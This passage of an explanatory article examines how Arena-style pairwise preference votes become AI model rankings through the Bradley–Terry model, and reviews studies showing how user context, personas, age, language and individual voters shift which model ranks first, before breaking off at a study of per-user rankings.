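# Testing whether AI preference evaluations measure the same thing across user contexts

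## How preference votes become a ranking, and what the ranking is assumed to measure

A preference evaluation ranks AI models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots, by asking a person or another language model which of two responses is better. The method suits requests that have no answer key, such as writing a condolence letter or planning a holiday, because most people can still choose between two responses. A statistical procedure uses many of these choices to give each model a score, and the scores determine the ranking.

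People want different things from a chatbot, and an evaluator who knows why somebody asked a question may prefer a different response than an evaluator who sees only the question. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that studies tests and questionnaires, has long worked on a similar problem, which is how to tell whether two groups score differently on a test because the groups differ or because the test works differently for them. Applying its methods to AI evaluations requires knowing how a model's score is produced.

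### From a prompt to a rank

The best-known public leaderboard of this kind is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their responses side by side without names. Arena's *How It Works* instructs visitors to decide which response "best fits your needs". They can vote for either response, call a tie, or mark both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* states that votes count toward the ranking only if the models were still anonymous.

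Visitors to the site are not told what "better" means. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the site, that a consistent grading rubric is hard to set across so many people, so they asked for a comparison instead of an absolute score. A strict visitor is strict toward both responses, so much of the strictness cancels out. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on a mean of 17.1%. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat, so voters became harder to please but still favored the same models. This is good evidence that preferences are stable over time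 within one pool of voters, but it doesn't show whether two different pools would agree.

Early versions of the scoring code counted both a tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, which discarded the voter's judgment that both responses were bad. A comment in the online discussion *Human level representation?* quotes the relevant lines.

Arena now fits its scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised it for chess in the 1920s and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each AI model *i* has one strength, θ<sub>i</sub>, and the difference between two strengths sets the odds that one beats the other:

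logit P(i beats j) = θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. A model that wins two votes out of three has odds of 2 to 1 and a logit of about 0.69. If two models are evenly matched, the odds are 1 to 1 and the logit is zero. An example with three invented models and 240 invented votes shows the arithmetic.

| Pair | Votes | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
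| A against B | 60 to 30 | 2 | 0.69 |
| B against C | 60 to 20 | 3 | 1.10 |
| A against C | 60 to 10 | 6 | 1.79 |

If C's strength is set to 0, B's is 1.10 and A's is 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79. These strengths predict odds of 6 to 1 for A against C, which matches the 60 to 10 vote in the last row. The odds multiply along a chain (2 × 3 = 6), and Hamilton and colleagues derive the whole model from this property. Real votes don't fit this exactly, so the software searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

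Putting C at 0 was an arbitrary choice. Adding the same number to every strength leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions don't change either (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Leaderboard operators therefore fix a zero by convention. They usually also rescale the numbers to resemble chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, A leads B by 120 points.

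The final step is to rank models by score. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520. On the chess convention, a seven-point lead means that Carbon would win about 51% of its decisive votes against Argon. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the rankings, treats the two as practically level. Arena also publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, calculated from confidence intervals, which allow for chance in who happened to vote. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Chance can matter a good deal when there are few votes. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other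 models in between. More votes reduce this kind of error, but they don't remove differences between kinds of voter.

### Who relies on the scores

Companies pay for this information. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026 by selling performance analytics to AI developers and other enterprises. Developers also put unreleased models on the site under codenames and use the votes to help choose which variant to release. Chen and colleagues also describe buyers who pick a model from a public leaderboard, and providers who watch user ratings for signs that a new release has got worse. Private versions exist too, such as the arena dashboard NVIDIA describes for outputs that have no ground truth to score against.

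Developers also use this equation in training. Fang and colleagues explain that the strength there belongs to a particular response to a particular prompt, and that developers use the fitted function to steer a model toward responses people prefer. A leaderboard gives only one number for the whole model.

### What one number takes for granted

Ranking models by a single score assumes that each model has one strength, which is the same for every prompt, evaluator and user. This is a strong assumption, and it can fail for any one of the three without failing for the others.

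The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the AI models fall in a single order. Among 427 models there are 90,951 pairs, each with its own winning probability, and Bradley–Terry describes them all with 426 free numbers by ruling out rock-paper-scissors cycles. If A and C in the invented example had split their seventy votes evenly, no three strengths could match the counts. The best fit would put A at about 0.65 and B at 0.46, and would predict that A beats C 66% of the time (compared with 50% in the votes) and beats B 55% of the time (compared with 67%). The ranking would still be A, B, C, and the scores alone would not show the poor fit.

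The ranking also depends on the mix of prompts. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) explicitly defines a model's overall score as the average of its scores on individual prompts, taken over the prompts people send. A model that writes good code but poor letters therefore gets a middling score, which changes with the mix. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the mix changed in May 2026, when Arena began to count votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had converted into comparisons. These votes brought longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. They also favored the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation, so Arena added terms to the fit to adjust for both.

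The 60-to-30 result for A against B could come from ninety people who each choose A with probability two thirds, or from sixty who always want A and thirty who always want B. The score is the same, but in the second case A would serve a third of the users badly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of evaluator effects among the ranking model's assumptions and notes that real data often violate these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify a hidden mixture of evaluator types. Labels for the voters would help, but the Arena votes that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analyses carry no voter identity. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) drops the assumption of no evaluator effects and treats users as belonging to types with different preferences, which seems the more natural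 starting point for a public website.

The fit also requires an unbiased sample of comparisons that connects every model to every other, either directly or through other models. Singh and colleagues show that developers who test many private variants and publish only the best one violate the assumption of unbiased sampling and inflate their scores.

### What the score should stand for

A construct is the property a score is meant to represent. When a doctor times a patient climbing stairs, the score is in seconds, but the construct is fitness. Arena's construct is hard to identify. Its instruction to voters refers to their own needs, while the leaderboard's heading is a question about which model is best at "everyday chat". In their conference slides, Chiang and colleagues call human satisfaction the ultimate metric. Satisfaction and needs can differ, since a flattering wrong answer may satisfy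 a voter without meeting their needs.

In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, refitted the scores to control for the length of a response and its use of headers, bold type and lists. GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, according to Arena, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Which ranking is right depends on whether these features are part of what "better" means.

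A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly, so we infer it from several observed answers. For example, a teacher infers a pupil's skill at arithmetic from the sums the pupil gets right. The strengths in the Bradley–Terry model are latent variables that we infer from votes.

User context means the user's purpose, knowledge, circumstances and preferences, which a short query often omits. A customer who asks a shop assistant for "a good knife" may be a chef, a camper or the parent of a small child. Arena visitors who judge a response to their own prompt already know the context, but evaluators who judge a response to someone else's prompt have to guess it. For instance, until Arena moved its video comparisons from the chat service Discord to its own site, people could vote on videos that someone else had requested.

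An LLM judge, a language model used as the evaluator, also has to guess about the user unless someone supplies a description. Its verdicts are typically probabilities rather than clicks. *Who can we trust?* (2026) corrects such verdicts for a systematic bias tied to the position of a response, then fits the Bradley–Terry model to them.

Measurement invariance means that responses of equal true quality get the same distribution of scores in every group or context. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos light on carpet lacks this property for weight. If two people both weigh themselves on carpet, their readings are still in the right order and differ by the right amount. If one uses the scale on carpet and the other on tiles, the heavier person may get the lower reading. In a preference evaluation, the language of the prompt, the evaluator's age, or a paragraph about the user might shift scores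 as the carpet does. Unlike carpet, which doesn't change anyone's weight, a fact about the user can also change which response is truly better for that user.

### Persons, items and their counterparts

The standard Rasch model describes how persons respond to items, such as pupils answering questions on a school test. It sets the logit of a correct answer equal to the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. If a pupil solved exactly one of two questions, the odds on which one it was depend only on the difference between the two difficulties, because the pupil's ability cancels out. Bradley–Terry has the same structure, and Hamilton and colleagues accordingly describe it as a conditional form of the Rasch model.

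Translated literally, this makes the evaluator the pupil and the two AI models the questions. But a leaderboard is meant to measure the models, which makes them the pupils. A preference vote involves models, prompts, evaluators and contexts, and the formula doesn't specify which role each one plays. The analyst has to assign the roles according to the purpose of the measurement.

| Role in a test | To score the models | To describe the evaluators |
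|---|---|---|
| Who or what the test measures | Models | Evaluators |
| Items | Prompts | Pairs of responses |
| Raters | Evaluators | None |
| Groups or conditions to compare | Evaluator groups, user contexts | Evaluator groups, user contexts |

In the middle column, the groups being compared, such as younger and older evaluators on a leaderboard, consist of raters, who are part of the measuring instrument. In a school test, the groups, such as boys and girls, consist of the people taking the test. Visitors to open arenas also write their own prompts, so if French speakers and English speakers rank the models differently, they may judge differently or may have asked for different things.

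A fit determines only the differences between scores on the same board, so IT之家 is right to warn against comparing scores across boards. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, scored 1,527 overall and 1,549 on Arena's board for software prompts on the same day, but the higher score doesn't show that the model is better at software than at chat in general.

The size of a point can also vary. If a group of evaluators shared everyone else's opinions but clicked at random half the time, a 2-to-1 preference for A over B would appear in their votes as 1.4 to 1. The gap in logits would shrink by half, from 0.69 to 0.34, without any disagreement. Interpreting different rankings from two groups or two context conditions therefore first requires establishing whether the scores are on a common scale.

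## What changes when evaluators are told about the user

An evaluator who judges responses to somebody else's query has to guess who is asking. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, add this guess to the Bradley–Terry model. In their version, an evaluator who sees only the query averages over the contexts that might lie behind it:

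advantage of A over B = Σ (probability of a context × advantage of A over B in that context)

A response's advantage is the difference in strength between it and the other response, measured on the logit scale. Suppose the query is "Is coffee good for you?" and response A lists the benefits, while response B opens with a warning about blood pressure. A is ahead by 1 for a healthy user, and B is ahead by 3 for a user with hypertension. An evaluator who thinks 20% of the people asking have hypertension gives A an average advantage of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and picks A 55% of the time. An evaluator who puts the share at 30% gets −0.2 and picks A 45% of the time. The two evaluators agree about what each user needs and disagree only about how likely the user is to have hypertension. Once told that the user has hypertension, both pick B 95% of the time.

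Pitis and colleagues also split an evaluator's error into two parts. If *c* is the user's true context and *ĉ* is the context the evaluator guesses, then

error ≤ |Δ<sub>c</sub> − Δ̂<sub>c</sub>| + |Δ̂<sub>c</sub> − Δ̂<sub>ĉ</sub>|

where Δ is the true advantage of one response over the other and Δ̂ is the evaluator's estimate of it. The left-hand term is the mistake the evaluator would make even with the right context. The right-hand term is the distance that a wrong guess moves the estimate. Describing the user to the evaluator removes the error from guessing, but an evaluator who misjudges what a known user needs will go on doing so.

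### An experiment with invented users

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether telling evaluators about the user changes which model wins. Its models date from 2024, so the results are no guide to today's rankings, but the study posed the question clearly and tested both people and LLM judges.

The study began with 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets, 2,500 of them from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o labeled 76% of the queries as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete (a query could get several labels). The study kept the 1,881 queries that three language models agreed needed context. The models then wrote up to ten follow-up questions, with possible answers, for each query. For a query about baking a first pumpkin pie, the questions covered dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available. GPT-4o picked one answer to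 each question so that the answers were consistent with each other. The resulting list was the user context, so it describes an invented user rather than a real one. In a check on 154 queries, most human annotators found about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

The experiment had three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the evaluators saw the context. In the second, only the evaluators saw it. In the third, the evaluators saw it and the models received it before answering. The researchers compared three pairs of models that were next to each other on the Arena leaderboard at the time. For each pair and setting, three people recruited through the crowdworking site Prolific judged each of 100 queries, which gave 2,700 human ratings. Five LLM judges also rated each pair, and neither model in a pair was used to judge it.

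The table gives the percentage of queries that each model won by majority vote. Ties make up the rest.

| Models compared | Evaluators | No context | Context for evaluators only | Context for evaluators and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini-1.5-Flash | People | 40.2 to 48.8 | 40.9 to 50.5 | 52.8 to 33.0 |
| | LLM judges | 39.1 to 53.0 | 53.7 to 46.0 | 68.1 to 31.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama-3.1-405B | People | 58.8 to 37.5 | 45.9 to 36.5 | 55.6 to 24.4 |
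| | LLM judges | 47.4 to 47.1 | 44.9 to 54.6 | 75.3 to 24.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B against Jamba-1.5-Large | People | 38.8 to 54.1 | 36.7 to 50.0 | 49.4 to 34.5 |
| | LLM judges | 55.2 to 39.2 | 46.7 to 52.9 | 63.9 to 35.9 |

When only the evaluators learned about the user (the middle column), the LLM judges changed their favorite in all three pairs, although they started from a virtual tie in the Claude pair. The human evaluators didn't change their favorite in any pair. In the last column, they changed it in two pairs, where GPT-4o and Gemma overtook their rivals. But the models had also read the context before writing the responses in that column, so only the middle column shows how context affects judgments of the same responses. The human change toward GPT-4o, for example, could mean that it is better than Gemini at using information about a user, which is a different skill from answering a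 query without context.

### How much of this is chance

The human percentages come from few queries. For GPT-4o against Gemini without context they correspond to 33 wins, 40 losses and 9 ties, or 82 queries. On the remaining 18, the three evaluators split three ways (one for each model and one for a tie), so there was no majority. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, of the gap between two shares p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> of the same *n* results is

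√[(p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> − (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²) / n]

This comes to 10.4 percentage points, which is larger than Gemini's 8.5-point lead. The human evaluators therefore did not show that Gemini was ahead.

When everyone had the context, GPT-4o led by 19.8 points on 91 queries, with a standard error of 9.5. The gap changed by 28.3 points between the two settings. If the two sets of results are independent, that change has a standard error of 14.1 points, so it is about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence. The gap for the Gemma pair changed by 30 points, also about two standard errors, and chance would seldom produce two shifts of this size in three comparisons. Some of the change in the human results is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

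The lack of human flips in the middle column is even weaker evidence. In the GPT-4o pair, when only the evaluators received the context, the human gap moved by about 1 point, with a standard error of 14 points, while the LLM judges' gap moved by 22 points. A human shift of 22 points would fit within the margin of error, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people respond less to context than LLM judges do. Sampling error doesn't explain the LLM judges' flips, because they rated up to 1,881 queries per pair and their standard error is only about 2 points.

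### The evaluators also got a different task

Malaviya and colleagues first asked the human evaluators who saw the context to check whether each response satisfied each constraint in the follow-up answers. With about nine constraints per query and two responses, these evaluators made about eighteen checks before giving an overall preference. Evaluators without context gave their preference without doing these checks.

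This is a serious confound, since a checklist can change a judgment by itself. It slows people down and makes them read both responses closely. It may also encourage them to count constraints, so that a response meeting six of nine looks better than one meeting five, even if the user with hypertension cares about only one constraint. The experiment had no group that read the same context without filling in the checklist, which would have separated the two effects.

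The LLM judges' instructions changed in a similar way. Without context, the judges had to choose the better response. With context, they had to check every follow-up answer and choose the response that incorporated more of the constraints and gave the most relevant and complete answer. The flips in the middle column may therefore come partly from the change in instructions. A judge following the new instructions might choose a long response that happens to cover many cases, even if a user would find it tiresome.

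The same confound affects the other results. Agreement between evaluators rose, and Malaviya and colleagues take this as a sign that context gives evaluators common ground. They measure agreement as the share of votes on a query that match the majority. Without context, people scored between 66% and 71%, but three evaluators who each picked at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would score 63%. When everyone had context, human agreement rose to between 74% and 76%, though only the 8.7-point rise in the Claude pair was statistically significant. The percentages imply that the three evaluators were unanimous on 18 of 100 queries in that pair without context and on 34 with it. This is a real improvement, but people who work through the same checklist would tend to agree more anyway. The LLM judges' agreement rose by 3 to 11 points, and every rise was significant.

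Once everyone had the context, ties became more common among human evaluators and rarer among LLM judges. Human ties rose in all three pairs, from 4% to 20% for Claude against Llama, while LLM judges' ties fell from between 6% and 8% to less than 1%. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people had no clear preference when both responses took good account of the user, while LLM judges still chose between them based on small differences in the constraints they met. If so, some of the very large leads LLM judges gave, such as Claude's 75 to 25, exaggerate differences that users would hardly notice.

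GPT-4o sorted the evaluators' written reasons into surface criteria, such as style, length and tone, and content criteria, such as correctness and relevance. When evaluators were given context about the user, the share of surface reasons fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. But adherence to the context counted as a content criterion, and the prompt told the LLM judges to mention which aspects of the context the better response had incorporated, so their share of content reasons was almost certain to rise. The increase is more informative for the human evaluators, although they had just completed a checklist about content, which may also have influenced their reasons.

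### The same advice for different people

A response to a query with no user context still suits some users better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default responses would serve different kinds of users. It gave the highest ratings for people with a basic understanding of the topic, Western cultural contexts, middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings of 25 queries per attribute correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for economic situation, so the income finding is less reliable.

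Medical or financial advice that doesn't suit the user can harm them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on eight themes, from debt to diet, with questions modeled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advising wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The researchers kept 72 profiles, each with fourteen facts such as income, health and family situation. OpenAI's o3 model then scored the safety of every response from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular profile. Because the response was the same both times, any change in score came from o3 and its instructions.

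One of the invented clients was a 17-year-old girl who had recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The response recommended weighing oneself once or twice a week, measuring one's waist, and cutting portions if the numbers didn't change. It mentioned checking with a professional after disordered eating only at the very end. This is sensible advice for a generic user, and o3 scored it 5. Kempermann and colleagues argue that the tracking could trigger a relapse in this girl. They report scores of 2 to 3 for their two case studies once the judge saw the user's profile.

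Across all the questions, the average score for highly vulnerable users fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, it rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

GPT-5 ranked first, Gemini 2.5 Pro second and Claude Sonnet 4 third in both health and finance, without a profile and at every level of vulnerability. Some of the gaps are tiny (5.08, 5.06 and 4.98 for health advice without a profile), so this order isn't firmly established. But every model's score dropped by 1.8 to 2.2 points for highly vulnerable users, while the largest gap between any two models in any condition was about half a point. A leaderboard built on these scores would have ranked the models the same way with or without the profiles, and a statement that a model's advice is "safe" would have been wrong for the users most at risk. This pattern makes sense because none of the three models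 knew anything about the user and all of them gave generic advice.

The true drop is probably smaller than two points, however. The rubric for particular users has two extra rules, which let the judge score one point lower than the framework suggests for a highly vulnerable user and one point higher for a user with strong resources, so up to half of the drop could come from the rubric. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't validate o3's scores against expert judgments. The case of the girl with anorexia makes the direction of the effect believable, but its size depends on a single LLM judge and how its instructions were worded.

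A second study tested whether real users would close the gap by mentioning the important facts themselves. It added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question, drawn from one of two lists. Professionals ranked the facts by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular language model users per theme said which ones they would be likely to mention. The two lists largely overlapped. For health themes, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts, and the choice of list made no significant difference to the scores.

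Disclosing five facts helped highly vulnerable users more than the paper's phrase "minimal impact" suggests. For financial advice, the gap between the score with a profile and the score without one shrank by half or more, for example from 1.88 to 0.71 points for Gemini. For health advice, it shrank by a little over a third for Claude and Gemini, and a gap of 1.3 to 1.4 points remained for all three models. The models gave these users better advice with these facts, and scores rose from 3 to nearly 4. However, people probably tell a chatbot less than five facts in a tidy paragraph, especially since the users only predicted what they would disclose.

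### Personas and informal testing

Programmers often ignore leaderboards and try a new model on their own work, a habit known as vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical users, of whom 82% had tested models this way and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers concluded that such users personalize both what they ask and how they judge the answer. They then built an automated version of vibe-testing that can vary the questions and the judging separately.

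The study used four personas, ranging from a beginner who wants clear explanations to an advanced developer who wants concise code. LLM judges compared pairs of models on 100 short Python problems from each persona's point of view. If only one program passed the tests, it won. Otherwise the judges compared the responses on qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's workflow, weighted by what the persona cared about.

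When the models received the original benchmark problem, the judges read the same two responses for every persona, but the results differed widely. GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from OpenAI, in 3% of comparisons for the beginner, 1% for the intermediate learner, 8% for the researcher and 91% for the advanced developer. Both models solved more than 90% of the problems, so style decided nearly every comparison. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor. Two of the three judges were the competing models, but excluding their votes only raised the beginner's figure to 7% and lowered the advanced developer's to 88%.

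This is a much stronger reversal than any in Malaviya and colleagues' middle column. If the four personas were weighted equally, GPT-5.1 would get about a quarter of the wins, which does not represent the result for any one persona well.

The researchers rewrote each problem in the persona's voice, adding its constraints and preferred style, and had the models answer again. GPT-5.1's win rates became 77%, 55%, 43% and 58%. The gap between its highest and lowest rates fell from 90 points to 34, presumably because both models could now adapt their style. Against GPT-4o, GPT-5.1's win rate had been 9% for the beginner and 88% for the advanced developer, and it was now at least 77% for every persona. Neutral paraphrases of the problems left the original pattern almost unchanged, so new wording alone didn't cause the shift. Adding only one to three words, such as "simple" before "function", raised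 the win rate for the beginner from 3% to 16%.

Users with the same expertise label can have different preferences. As a check on the invented personas, Itzhak and colleagues built two profiles from public material, one from a beginner's posts on Reddit and one from an advanced coding channel on YouTube. On 25 of the original problems, GPT-5.1 won 4% of comparisons for the Reddit beginner, close to its rate for the invented beginner. For the YouTube profile it won 28%, compared with 91% for the invented advanced developer, probably because that profile also includes a preference for simple explanations that suit the channel's audience. An evaluation that described users only by expertise would treat these two advanced users as the same.

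Six graduate students repeated a small part of the judging. On the original problems, they agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time, and their comparisons included GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, where the persona had reversed the winner. But the researchers had chosen shorter responses on which at least two LLM judges already agreed, which made high agreement more likely. On the eight rewritten problems in the sample, the students agreed with one another only 40% of the time and with the LLM judges 50% of the time, while the LLM judges agreed with one another on every item. The students found the long responses exhausting and admitted to skimming. The human judgments therefore give some support to the finding that a persona changes how the same response is judged, but the evidence for the effect of rewriting the problem comes only from LLM judges.

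### Whether LLM judges use what they are told

Most of this evidence depends on LLM judges, so it matters whether they use a description of the user as a person would. If they don't, some error remains even after they learn the true context. Pitis and colleagues measured this error with more than 20,000 synthetic examples in which the preference reverses when the context changes. In one, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A response covering nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, while one covering the economics of the pizza business is better for a business competition. Because every preference reverses, each judge was necessarily right about half the time without context.

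When the context stated the criterion, GPT-4 Turbo was right 90% of the time and people 97%. When the context only described the situation and the judge had to infer the criterion, GPT-4 Turbo fell to 75% and people to 95%. User profiles usually require this kind of inference. A much smaller model reached 96% after training on similar examples, so the weakness was not inherent to language models.

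Some judges also kept favoring the responses they normally prefer when explicitly instructed not to. Pitis and colleagues told judges to rate bad responses higher, then compared their choices with the original human votes from Chatbot Arena. The smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct still agreed with the voters 70% of the time, close to its normal 73%. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72% to 39%, but reversing every choice would have lowered it to 28%.

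In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 models classify requests as safe or unsafe. Explaining recent slang that the models didn't know improved their accuracy score by about 10% on average, and irrelevant explanations did little harm. But the models were unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of "unsafe" that conflicted with their training. LLM judges may therefore accept new facts about a user more readily than a user's unusual standards.

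*Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) compares LLM judgments of document relevance in web search with and without a persona, and reports that they are similar for most models. Adding the persona also didn't consistently bring the judgments closer to human ones. The relevance of a document may depend less on the reader than the quality of advice does, but a judge that ignored the persona would produce the same result.

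*PersEvalBench* (2026) separates these explanations by using responses with known faults. Some fail to use information about the user that they should have used. In a shared set of 100 scenarios, human annotators who saw the full context recognized 94% of these failures, and the best LLM judge recognized 64%. In about 27% of such cases, the LLM judges made the opposite complaint, that the response was too personal. They cited real facts from the user's history but misjudged which ones applied and how much they mattered. Malaviya and colleagues gave their LLM judges a list of constraints and told them to check each one, so those judges did not have to work out which facts mattered. This may be why they reacted so strongly to the context.

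## How rankings differ between age groups, languages and individuals

Researchers invented most of the users in the studies above, and language models did much of the judging. Votes from real people also produce different rankings when researchers split them by age, language or voter. But each split leaves fewer votes for each ranking, so some of the differences arise by chance. Others arise because the groups asked the models about different things.

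### Age groups in HUMAINE

HUMAINE is a preference evaluation designed to compare demographic groups. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. They recruited through Prolific, where all three work, and set quotas for 22 groups, such as 18-to-34-year-olds in the UK or Republicans in the US. Participants picked their own topic, and every message they typed went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they said which model was better in four categories: task performance; communication style; smoothness of the interaction; and trust, ethics and safety. They then chose an overall winner. They could call a tie on any of the five questions.

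Petrova and colleagues ranked AI models within each group using a statistical model that adjusts each AI model's strength for the evaluator's age, ethnicity and politics. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but Magistral Medium, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among 18-to-34-year-olds in the US and second in the UK. Among people aged 55 and over, Magistral Medium ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

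Some of this variation in rank is chance. Participants in each stratum made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared in only about 130 to 190 of them, and its share of wins has a standard error of about four percentage points. Many of the lower-ranked models are too close together to separate even with all the data. The paper doesn't report how far ranks would move if participants were grouped at random. The shifts for ethnicity and politics give a rough idea, because those categories divide the same people into groups that are smaller on average, where chance should matter more. The age shift is about twice as large, so age probably makes a real difference. The comparison isn't exact, since the statistical model shrinks small group differences toward zero and does this more strongly for ethnicity and politics.

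Participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but on the overall winner only 10% of the time. Most conversations were requests for information, and a question about football, for example, seldom reveals a difference in safety. Ties on task performance rose from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell the models apart on usefulness. A general reluctance to pick winners doesn't explain the pattern, because it would have raised ties on communication style too. Older participants may instead have asked more questions that both models answered well.

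A later report, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, covers 51 models and data up to June 2026. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how individuals judge. Yet some models' ranks differ by three to four places between the US and the UK. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank higher in the US, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank higher in the UK. Prolific explains that a slight leaning in each person's votes can move a model several places when thousands of people vote.

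A voter's country can explain very little of the variance in individual votes and still change which model ranks first. Suppose model A wins 55% of American votes against model B and 45% of British votes, with equal numbers from each country. Country then shifts the chance of a vote for A by 0.05 from the average of 0.5. The variance of a single vote at even odds is 0.25, so country explains 0.05² / 0.25 = 1% of the variance. Knowing a voter's country would be almost useless for predicting their vote. But on the Elo scale used in chess, A is 35 points ahead in the US and 35 behind in the UK. By comparison, the gap between first and second on Arena's leaderboard was seven points in November 2026.

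### Languages on Arena

Arena records the language of each prompt but doesn't collect voters' ages. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* analyses 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages. It reports that 72% of these votes cancel out, meaning each is matched by someone else's opposite vote on the same two models. The paper treats this as a sign that the global ranking hides groups with conflicting preferences.

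The cancellation figure is weak evidence for that. If A beats B by 64 votes to 36, the 36 votes for B cancel 36 of the votes for A, which removes 72 of the 100. Closely matched models produce such splits even when all voters share the same preferences and choose with some randomness. The paper's own global ranking predicts nearly the same result. Its scores have a standard deviation of roughly 70 points, judging by the twenty it lists, so about three quarters of the decisive votes would cancel even if every voter chose with the probabilities implied by that single ranking.

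The rankings appear to vary more by language, but some of this variation may come from small samples. Grok-4 ranks third globally but last of the 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali. Across the language-family rankings, each of the global top five is on average 5 to 14 places away from its global rank. The paper fits a ranking to any group with at least 50 votes. With 50 votes among 52 models, each model appears fewer than two times on average, so a model can come last because it lost once. In the Italian votes on creative writing, for example, one voter preferred Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini and another preferred o3 to an Amazon model. Nobody compared a model from the first pair with one from the second, but the software still ranked all four.

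The paper also reports that voters within a language agree much more than voters overall, but it measures this agreement on the same votes it used to fit each ranking. A Bradley–Terry model with 51 free parameters can reproduce nearly all of 50 votes, even if people clicked at random. The paper did find much less apparent agreement in random groups of votes, but this rules out overfitting as the explanation only if those groups were as small as the language groups.

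*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides Arena votes into only four language groups, so tiny samples are less of a concern. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the single best choice for all voters together, but getting the best possible result for the worst-served language group required a mix of four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This is better evidence that the best model depends on the language, although it doesn't show whether speakers of those languages want different things or the models write some languages better than others.

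### Rankings for single users

An older set of Arena votes, LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*, can be split by individual voter because it gives each one an anonymous ID. It contains 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of the 115 users who had cast at least 25 votes, then calculated the correlation between each personal ranking and the global one. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

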